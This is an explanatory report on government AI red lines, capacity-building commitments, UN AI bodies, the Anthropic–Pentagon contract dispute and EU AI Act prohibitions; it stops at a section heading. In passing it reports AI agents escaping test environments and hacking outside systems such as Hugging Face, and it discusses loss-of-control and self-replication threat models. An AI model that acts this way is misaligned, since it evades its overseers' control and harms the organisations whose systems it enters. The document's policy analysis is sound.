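# Government red lines for AI and international commitments to build AI capacity

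## What are AI red lines and capacity-building commitments?

An AI red line is a limit that AI systems, or the people using them, may not cross, whatever the benefit. For example, a red line might forbid any machine from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. A capacity-building commitment is a promise to help another country gain the people, equipment, data and institutions it needs to use, develop and govern AI.

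Red lines restrict AI, while capacity-building commitments help countries develop and use it. The two often appear together partly because of where the technology comes from. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the United States and China build most of the leading models, while the risks are global. Governments elsewhere want protection from the technology, and many want a share of it at least as much.

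### What counts as a red line

Schwab and colleagues take their definition from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society appeal to governments, which defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The phrase "under any circumstances" distinguishes red lines from ordinary regulation, which weighs harms against benefits. A drug regulator, for example, will approve a medicine with serious side effects if it saves enough lives. Whoever draws a red line does this weighing once, in advance, and the decision stands even when an exception is tempting. Most legal limits on AI are less strict. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions into absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoriums and restrictions, and count only some of these as red lines.

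A red line should be clear enough for two honest inspectors to agree on whether an AI system has crossed it, whereas they could disagree about whether the same system complies with a principle such as "AI should be fair." *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, shows how hard it can be to turn a principle into a red line. A government that wanted to forbid "power-seeking" by AI, for example, would have to decide whether the ban covers a persuasive answer or a request for more computing time to finish a harmless job. The essay proposes marking one boundary where conduct is plainly acceptable and another where it is plainly unacceptable, then working through cases until little between them is unclear. Self-replication, in which a system copies itself without human approval, is easier to define because someone can observe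 the copying.

A duty to manage risk is not a red line either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk management as the systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and governing risks. A company under such a duty has to do this work but may then go ahead with some risk remaining, whereas a red line determines whether it may go ahead at all.

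The third source of confusion is the numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can legally train and sell a model above this threshold, but they take on extra obligations, which bring scrutiny and paperwork.

### Use lines, behaviour lines and capability thresholds

A use line limits what people may do with AI. The standard example is a ban on social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them accordingly. The EU has adopted such a ban. A behaviour line limits what an AI system may do, for example by forbidding it from copying itself to another computer without permission.

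Concern about impersonation, for example, can produce either a use line or a behaviour line. A use line forbids a fraudster from directing a system to mimic someone's voice, even though the system could do it. A behaviour line requires the developer to build a system that never claims to be human, even when a user asks it to. The choice determines when a breach can be caught. Schwab and colleagues note that banning a use leads regulators to police conduct, while banning what a system can do requires testing before release. They add a further category, bans on harmful outcomes regardless of cause, which depend on incident reports and liability. In the twenty jurisdictions they mapped, prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Most of these rules can therefore be enforced only after somebody has done harm.

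A capability threshold is a level of measured ability in a model at which a set response becomes mandatory. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for hacking. If a model reaches the level OpenAI labels critical, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Other developers have published similar documents. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the responses in these documents include pausing deployment and tightening information security, but the thresholds are largely qualitative, which leaves room for argument about whether a model has reached one.

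Capability thresholds are borderline cases of red lines. A threshold that triggers only more tests is a prompt for scrutiny, while one that triggers a halt works as a red line for as long as the halt lasts. Even then, the threshold usually allows exceptions. At the 2024 Seoul AI summit, companies pledged to identify the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", a condition that allows some of the weighing that a strict red line rules out. Thresholds still belong to the subject because they are the furthest developers have gone in writing down limits on dangerous abilities.

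### The parts of a complete red line

A complete red line specifies whom it binds, what it forbids, which exceptions apply, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. Few published red lines specify all five. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* does not endorse any particular list, but one of its illustrations includes a prohibition and an exception: it would rule out building or releasing AI that can copy itself, or that is capable of "significantly improving" itself, without "explicit human authorisation".

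The sentence does not specify whom it binds. It could apply only to the company that trains a model, or also to a hobbyist who downloads a copy and modifies it, or to a government laboratory. The exception for "explicit human authorisation" is also unclear, because an employee of the developer could give that authorisation, which would let the company excuse itself. A red line can have an exception without becoming a balancing exercise, provided that the drafters fix the exception's terms beforehand. A careful draft would name the person or office with power to authorise.

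The developer or an independent evaluator could test whether a model complies with a red line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* puts the burden of proof on developers, by analogy with nuclear power, where an operator must show that failure is extraordinarily unlikely before the plant starts up. The essay acknowledges that developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay inside a line. A critic could fairly reply that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban on the technology. The essay accepts that consequence and would require developers to redesign their systems.

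The last part is the consequence, which might be a fine, a withdrawn licence or an order to shut a system down. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* outlines a system in which a treaty would harmonise the rules, national governments would license and audit developers and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. Existing arrangements fall far short of this. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

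### Technical and legal terms

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, often counted in total arithmetic operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Lawmakers need a fixed criterion, so California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

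A practical advantage of counting training operations is that outsiders can estimate the number. Schwab and colleagues used published estimates to conclude that the models of Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fall below California's threshold. But the count measures the computation that went into a model rather than what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. A count of training operations misses the gains from that extra computing power.

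Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses almost the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, and colleagues define it more strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In the summer of 2026, during an evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little human oversight) breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident falls between the two definitions. It could be stopped, so it does not meet the stricter one, but Bengio argued that the three conditions researchers had warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended),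 the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. If a government based a red line on the stricter definition, it would prohibit only situations in which it could no longer do anything about the breach.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems with little or no human direction. It is often proposed as a red line but is hard to define. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One difficulty they raised is that automated tools already help build AI, so a broad definition would cover routine engineering. A narrower definition may lose its connection to the runaway progress that prompted the worry. "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes", one participant said. The problem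 of definition also makes one half of the self-replication line above harder to check than the other, since an inspector can look for a copy but there is no agreed measure of "significantly improving".

A binding text creates legal duties, while a non-binding one records an intention that no court can enforce. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that binds the states that join it. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI has far wider backing, from all 193 of the organisation's member states, but its call to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance is not legally binding, despite the firm wording.

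Non-binding commitments are much more common than binding ones. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues catalogued are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments never define general-purpose AI. Voluntary commitments may still matter, since the same study cites practitioners who expect them to start functioning like regulation through shared assessments and market expectations.

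### What capacity-building adds to access

Access to AI means being able to use a product. A hospital with an internet connection and a budget can get access in an afternoon by subscribing to a foreign company's chatbot. Capacity is what the hospital and its government would need to use that chatbot well or do without it: staff who can judge its advice in the local language, secure storage for patient records, computers that could run an alternative, and a regulator with the power to stop its use. The hospital and its government would keep most of this capacity even if they lost access because the supplier raised its prices or left the country.

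After the first UN conference on AI governance in July 2026, its two chairs reported emerging agreement among governments that "capacity, not access alone" has to be built. Their summary, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* from ODET, the UN's digital technology office, lists divides in infrastructure, connectivity, computing power, data, skills, and technical and institutional capacity. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* says the aim is for countries, particularly developing ones, to develop, shape and govern AI. Civil-society groups wanted a broader definition of capacity, and the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks governments to include human rights capacities alongside technical and institutional ones.

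A country can gain one of these abilities without another. A new data centre, for example, helps a country develop AI but does not train inspectors. States with little or no AI industry still need the capacity to govern AI because, as Schwab and colleagues put it, they must govern models made elsewhere by companies they cannot license or tax.

Access to AI remains uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably remained below 10 per cent. Capacity-building programmes therefore often include access.

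### The institutions involved

Every UN member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions generally carry political weight but do not legally bind states. One resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created two other bodies that come up often in this subject and limited both to non-military AI, so proposals about autonomous weapons have to go to other forums.

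The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints for three years, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. They write reports assessing the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Under the Panel's mandate, these reports may inform policy but not prescribe it, so the Panel can describe how a system might escape control but cannot tell governments which red lines to set.

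The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political counterpart, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The UN counted delegations from 163 countries at the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the second meeting's chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they must also hold talks among governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities.

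National AI safety or security institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. One of them, Britain's AI Security Institute, disclosed in July 2026 nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

These bodies often address limits on AI and offers of help in the same document. The UN General Assembly resolution that set up the Dialogue put safe and trustworthy systems and "robust human oversight" on the agenda, along with support for high-performance computing and skills in developing countries. It does not use the term "red line". UN Secretary-General António Guterres did use the term at the Geneva meeting, where he named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing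 AI Together* reports that participants at a side meeting that week pressed for agreed red lines and for workable rules on liability and remedy, including the judicial capacity-building that courts would need to apply them.

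## What role do governments play in setting red lines?

Governments write AI laws, negotiate treaties and host meetings where officials and companies argue about limits. They also test AI models, buy them and use them, sometimes in war. These roles can conflict. For example, a government may outlaw mass surveillance while one of its agencies tries to buy tools for it.

### Lawmaker, negotiator and convener

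Only lawmakers can make a red line binding on everyone in a territory. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, does this by backing its bans with fines. US President Donald Trump took a lighter approach in June 2026, signing an executive order that invited developers to share advanced models with the government before release. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) contrasted the order with the EU's binding rules and quoted Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety group Future of Life Institute. Aguirre welcomed the order but wanted the government to have the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk".

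National laws generally apply only within a country's borders, so governments also negotiate international limits on AI. The 46 members of the Council of Europe negotiated its convention on AI with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States. These governments were negotiating limits on themselves as well as on others, and they reached agreement partly by leaving themselves a good deal of freedom. Each party can choose how to deal with private companies, for example, and the treaty does not cover national defence.

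Governments can convene meetings on AI and decide who is heard and on what subject. France did this on 23 September 2026, when it called a UN Security Council meeting on AI at which the heads of leading AI companies asked governments to set limits. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse. Both men also called on the world to keep power over AI from concentrating in one company or country.

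France brought Amodei and Altman before the Council, but the governments there disagreed about how to respond. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and promised to make a single set of global safety standards central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, differed on what they wanted. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and warned against blocs and "digital hegemony".

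Hosts also influence their summits' declarations. The trade publication MeriTalk compared the declaration from the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain with the one from New Delhi in 2026. The Bletchley declaration concentrated on safety and equitable access, while the New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, an emphasis close to the Trump administration's position.

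### Tester, buyer and user

In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate companies' models before public release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The June executive order added a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the administration will use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* lists the Defense Department among those involved, so a department that buys these models for military use also helps decide which of them need special scrutiny.

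The June framework is voluntary, and the administration has kept it private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that officials had asked companies for versions of their models as close to launch as possible, which leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. While the framework is private, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has set a red line at all, though some secrecy is sensible because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers.

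A government can impose limits without passing a law if it refuses to buy certain AI systems. In *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, published on ReliefWeb, a group of UN experts on business and human rights urged states to be responsible "regulators, procurers, and deployers of AI". In June 2026, the UN human rights office recommended independent human rights assessments for public purchases, continued monitoring, and contract clauses that hold suppliers to account, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

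Governments can also use their purchasing power to remove limits on how AI is used. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add restrictions of their own.

Governments also use AI, and they are often the users people most want to restrain, so some proposed red lines would restrict their own agencies. The UN experts asked states to draw red lines against remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance and predictive policing, which mainly serve police and intelligence services. The human rights office wants states to refrain from using AI, or prohibit its use, in law enforcement, border control, welfare administration or military operations wherever they cannot effectively mitigate the risks.

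### The national-security exemptions

The EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both largely avoid setting red lines for national security uses of AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. Under the same article, the Act does not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to national governments.

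The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for national security. Suppose an interior ministry buys a facial recognition system. If its intelligence service uses the system only to track foreign spies, the Act does not apply. If the ministry then lends the system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use, even if the developer designed it for intelligence work. The police have no blanket exemption, but some of the Act's individual bans include exceptions for them.

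The Council of Europe's wording is looser. Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This covers more than the EU's "exclusively" does, because an activity can be "related to" national security while also serving other purposes. The exemption is given on the understanding that such activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions, but the convention creates no court to test whether they do. It excludes defence outright: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

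Governments have reasons for these exemptions beyond self-interest. Intelligence services cannot easily open their systems to a civilian regulator, and a state may hesitate to bind its military when an adversary has not done the same. Other laws still apply, including constitutions, surveillance statutes and the law of war. But the exemptions remove AI-specific rules where a state can do the most damage with the technology. Where legislation exempts the military, the only AI-specific limits may be those in a supplier's contract.

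### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The main test of such a contract is the dispute between Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national-security work but kept two use lines, which prohibit "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

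Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the confrontation from the later court opinion. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The term would have left existing law as the only limit on Claude's use, and the government's own lawyers would have been the first to interpret that law.

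In response, Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". He acted under a 2018 procurement law that lets the government exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The determination applies to defence contractors' work for the Pentagon as well as to the military itself.

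Most of the reasons came from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model's guardrails. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which he took as a reason to worry that the company might disable its software. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

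The department had relied on two separate laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside a designation made under the narrower law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that she called it "unlawful retaliation". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) includes Lin's finding that officials had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its own model.

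On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the broader 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority read that law as covering any risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, whatever the motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The court also found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but concluded that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term.

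Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and she took this to mean that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She added that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless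 the full court takes the case, the September ruling leaves the label in place. Lin's ruling against the other designation also stands.

The two courts decided whether the government had lawfully excluded a supplier that refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance at home, not whether the military may use AI in those ways. The D.C. Circuit majority did comment on the larger issue, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". A red line is supposed to rule out that kind of balancing. If the ruling stands, a company can keep its red line when selling to the government, but it may lose the government's business and that of government contractors.

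### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump and six company leaders signed a short statement at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Most coverage calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term that Trump ordered federal agencies that day to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

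The accord commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
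- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" at some point, and committed to taking the steps whether or not that happens.

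*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The accord contains little that would count as a red line. The closest is the clause on hacking, which calls for controls against the behaviour but attaches no consequence to it. None of the four layers specifies a level of danger at which a company must stop training or withhold a model. Each company finds its own auditor and decides which findings count as problems and how quickly to fix them, and no regulator takes part. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which in legal terms means non-binding, and said that AI firms should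 police themselves. He also compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), although courts enforce constitutions.

The White House had already tried this in 2023, when the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from seven companies. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but the reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord is more detailed about a company's internal structure, and outside auditors could produce evidence that legislators later rely on, but it still does not make companies accountable to anyone else. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.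 Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president, JD Vance, presented it as working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### Federal policy on state AI laws

American states have been more willing to legislate, as California did with Senate Bill 53. The Trump administration has tried to limit such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

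An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until Congress or a court acts, developers have to obey the state laws, even if the White House opposes them.

The argument has since moved to what a national law should contain. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. The same week, OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The administration has also moved a little. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Brisbois, calls the June order on model testing a notable departure for a White House that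 had consistently resisted anything that might slow AI down. But the administration's federal measures remain voluntary, and in September Congress was still debating how to regulate frontier AI. If Washington overrode state laws before writing binding rules, it would replace existing limits with voluntary commitments.

### Should governments draw the lines?

One reason to want governments to set red lines is legitimacy. Decisions about surveillance or autonomous weapons affect everyone, and voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. This is a good argument for legislation but a weaker one for executive discretion. Congress never voted on the contract term that Hegseth demanded, and voters cannot judge a testing framework that they are not allowed to read. A government's electoral legitimacy is also limited to its own country, since people in Kenya and Brazil use American models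 but cannot vote in American elections.

Competition is another reason for governments to set red lines. A company that holds back on its own risks losing business to one that does not, as Anthropic found when it lost the Pentagon as a customer. The financial stakes make restraint harder. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A law that binds every firm removes the competitive disadvantage of caution. But governments compete too. Washington and Beijing both want to lead in AI, so a purely national red line moves the problem from companies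 to states, which fear falling behind each other.

Governments can also enforce red lines. A state can fine a company, revoke a licence or order a product off the market, while the signatories of a voluntary accord can at most embarrass each other. But a government has to give these powers to a body that will use them, and almost none of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied have them. A state can also use its power to punish a company for keeping a limit, as happened in the Anthropic case.

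Law is often criticized as slow and rigid. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. Drafters can reduce this problem by writing the prohibition into law and leaving the technical test to a body that can revise it. The AI Act partly does this. The Commission can change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law, and it must review the list of banned practices every year. Red lines are also meant to be somewhat rigid, because a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons would offer little protection if it were easy to amend.

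Governments are short of expertise, and the companies know their own models best. Axios reported, for example, that CAISI's director, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out after four days. The answer is to hire and keep better people, since governments already regulate aircraft and medicines that private firms understand better than they do. Even with leading researchers on staff, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments.

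Critics also warn of lost innovation. Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development, and that the United States wanted its allies to share in the benefits. How much a red line limits innovation depends on its breadth. A ban on helping people build biological weapons would barely affect ordinary software firms, but a loosely worded ban on AI that improves AI could halt routine engineering. The risk to innovation therefore seems a better argument for drafting limits carefully than for having none.

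The strongest objection to letting governments set red lines is that they are among the most likely to cross them. Governments carry out most mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and a government that draws the lines can exempt itself. Companies could enforce limits instead, as Anthropic did for a time. But Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security customers once and could do so again, and the Pentagon can look for a supplier with no such terms. A statute that bound the state's own agencies, enforced by independent courts, would be harder to abandon. The EU and the Council of Europe have shown that governments will write binding rules for AI, but both left national security out of them.

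## Which uses of AI have governments banned outright?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed list of banned AI uses in binding law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained four bans, covering subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, some kinds of social scoring, and some live face recognition by police. Data protection bodies and campaign groups such as Access Now gave their views during the negotiations, according to the academic paper *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The Act passed in 2024 with eight bans, and legislators added two more in 2026.

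The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines that explain each ban with examples. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its advice to companies in *Prohibited practices* on these guidelines. But the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the bans authoritatively.

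### Manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability

To enforce the ban on manipulation, a regulator has to prove four things. The system must use techniques that are subliminal (working below conscious awareness) or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It must distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" (Article 5, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*). The person affected must take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Finally, significant harm must follow or be reasonably likely to follow.

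Suppose an online casino uses AI to detect when a player is about to stop, then displays a false message that a jackpot is close. The message is deceptive, and a player who loses their savings has suffered significant harm. A shoe shop that used the same trick to sell one extra pair would probably fall outside the ban but still break consumer law. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, the Commission's guidelines give the similar example of AI-enabled "dark patterns", or deceptive designs, that push users into substantial financial commitments.

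This ban has no list of exceptions, but it applies only when the harm requirement is met, and the guidelines treat ordinary persuasion as lawful. A company can breach it unintentionally, because it covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. The third element is probably the hardest to prove, since an inspector has to show what a person would have decided without the system's influence.

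The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies when a system takes advantage of a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. The test is again distorted behaviour and significant harm, but no deceptive technique is required. One example in the guidelines is an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges. The main exception, which also applies to the manipulation ban, is for lawful medical treatment such as psychotherapy. The ban covers only the listed vulnerabilities, so a regulator would probably have to use the manipulation ban against a chatbot that exploited the grief of a healthy, prosperous adult.

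### Social scoring and crime prediction

Article 5 defines social scoring as evaluating or classifying people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. This is legal unless the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to the behaviour. The first condition would cover a city that refused parking permits to residents with overdue library books. The Commission's examples include a welfare agency that used AI to score claimants on unrelated data such as their origin or race.

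Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as public bodies, but exempts credit checks, insurance risk scores and fraud detection if they serve a legitimate purpose, use relevant data and have proportionate safeguards. Much therefore has to be decided case by case. For example, a lender and a regulator could argue for years about whether shopping habits are relevant to a loan and whether the resulting interest rate is proportionate.

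The ban on predicting crime covers assessments of a person's risk of committing an offence that are "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. For example, police may not flag someone as a likely terrorist based only on their age, nationality and type of car. WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) gives this ban the heading "Minority report", after the story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. The main exception is for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

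The word "solely" severely limits this ban. A system that combines a profile with a record of earlier offences falls outside its plain wording. In principle, so does software that predicts where burglaries will happen, because the ban covers only predictions about individuals. Campaigners who had asked for an end to predictive policing got a ban on only its crudest form. Defenders of the wording can answer that police have always judged suspects partly on their records, and that many of the remaining systems must follow the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which include human oversight.

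### Faces, emotions and sensitive traits

Of the eight bans, the one on scraping faces comes closest to an absolute red line. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that creates or expands a face recognition database through "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or CCTV. The ban has no exception for police, research or consent, and a regulator does not have to prove harm. The guidelines treat scraping as untargeted when a tool collects as many faces as it can, so a search for pictures of one missing child is outside the ban. Collecting faces to train a model that generates images of fictitious people is also outside the ban, because it does not produce a recognition database.

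Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the guidelines, the ban concerns inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It therefore does not cover software that looks for anger in the text of an employee's emails, though privacy and labour law may forbid such software. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions, so an airline may use a system that detects a drowsy pilot. Under the guidelines, the exceptions are narrow, and general monitoring of stress at work does not count as a medical use. A call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices, but not in its agents'.

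The remaining ban in this group covers systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by inferring their race, sexuality or sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical beliefs. An app that claimed to tell from a photograph whether someone was gay would breach it. The main exception lets people label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer may sort images by skin colour to check that a medical system works equally well for everyone. The exception also mentions law enforcement, where a filter that narrows a set of photographs can be hard to distinguish from one that targets a group.

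### Live face recognition at a railway station

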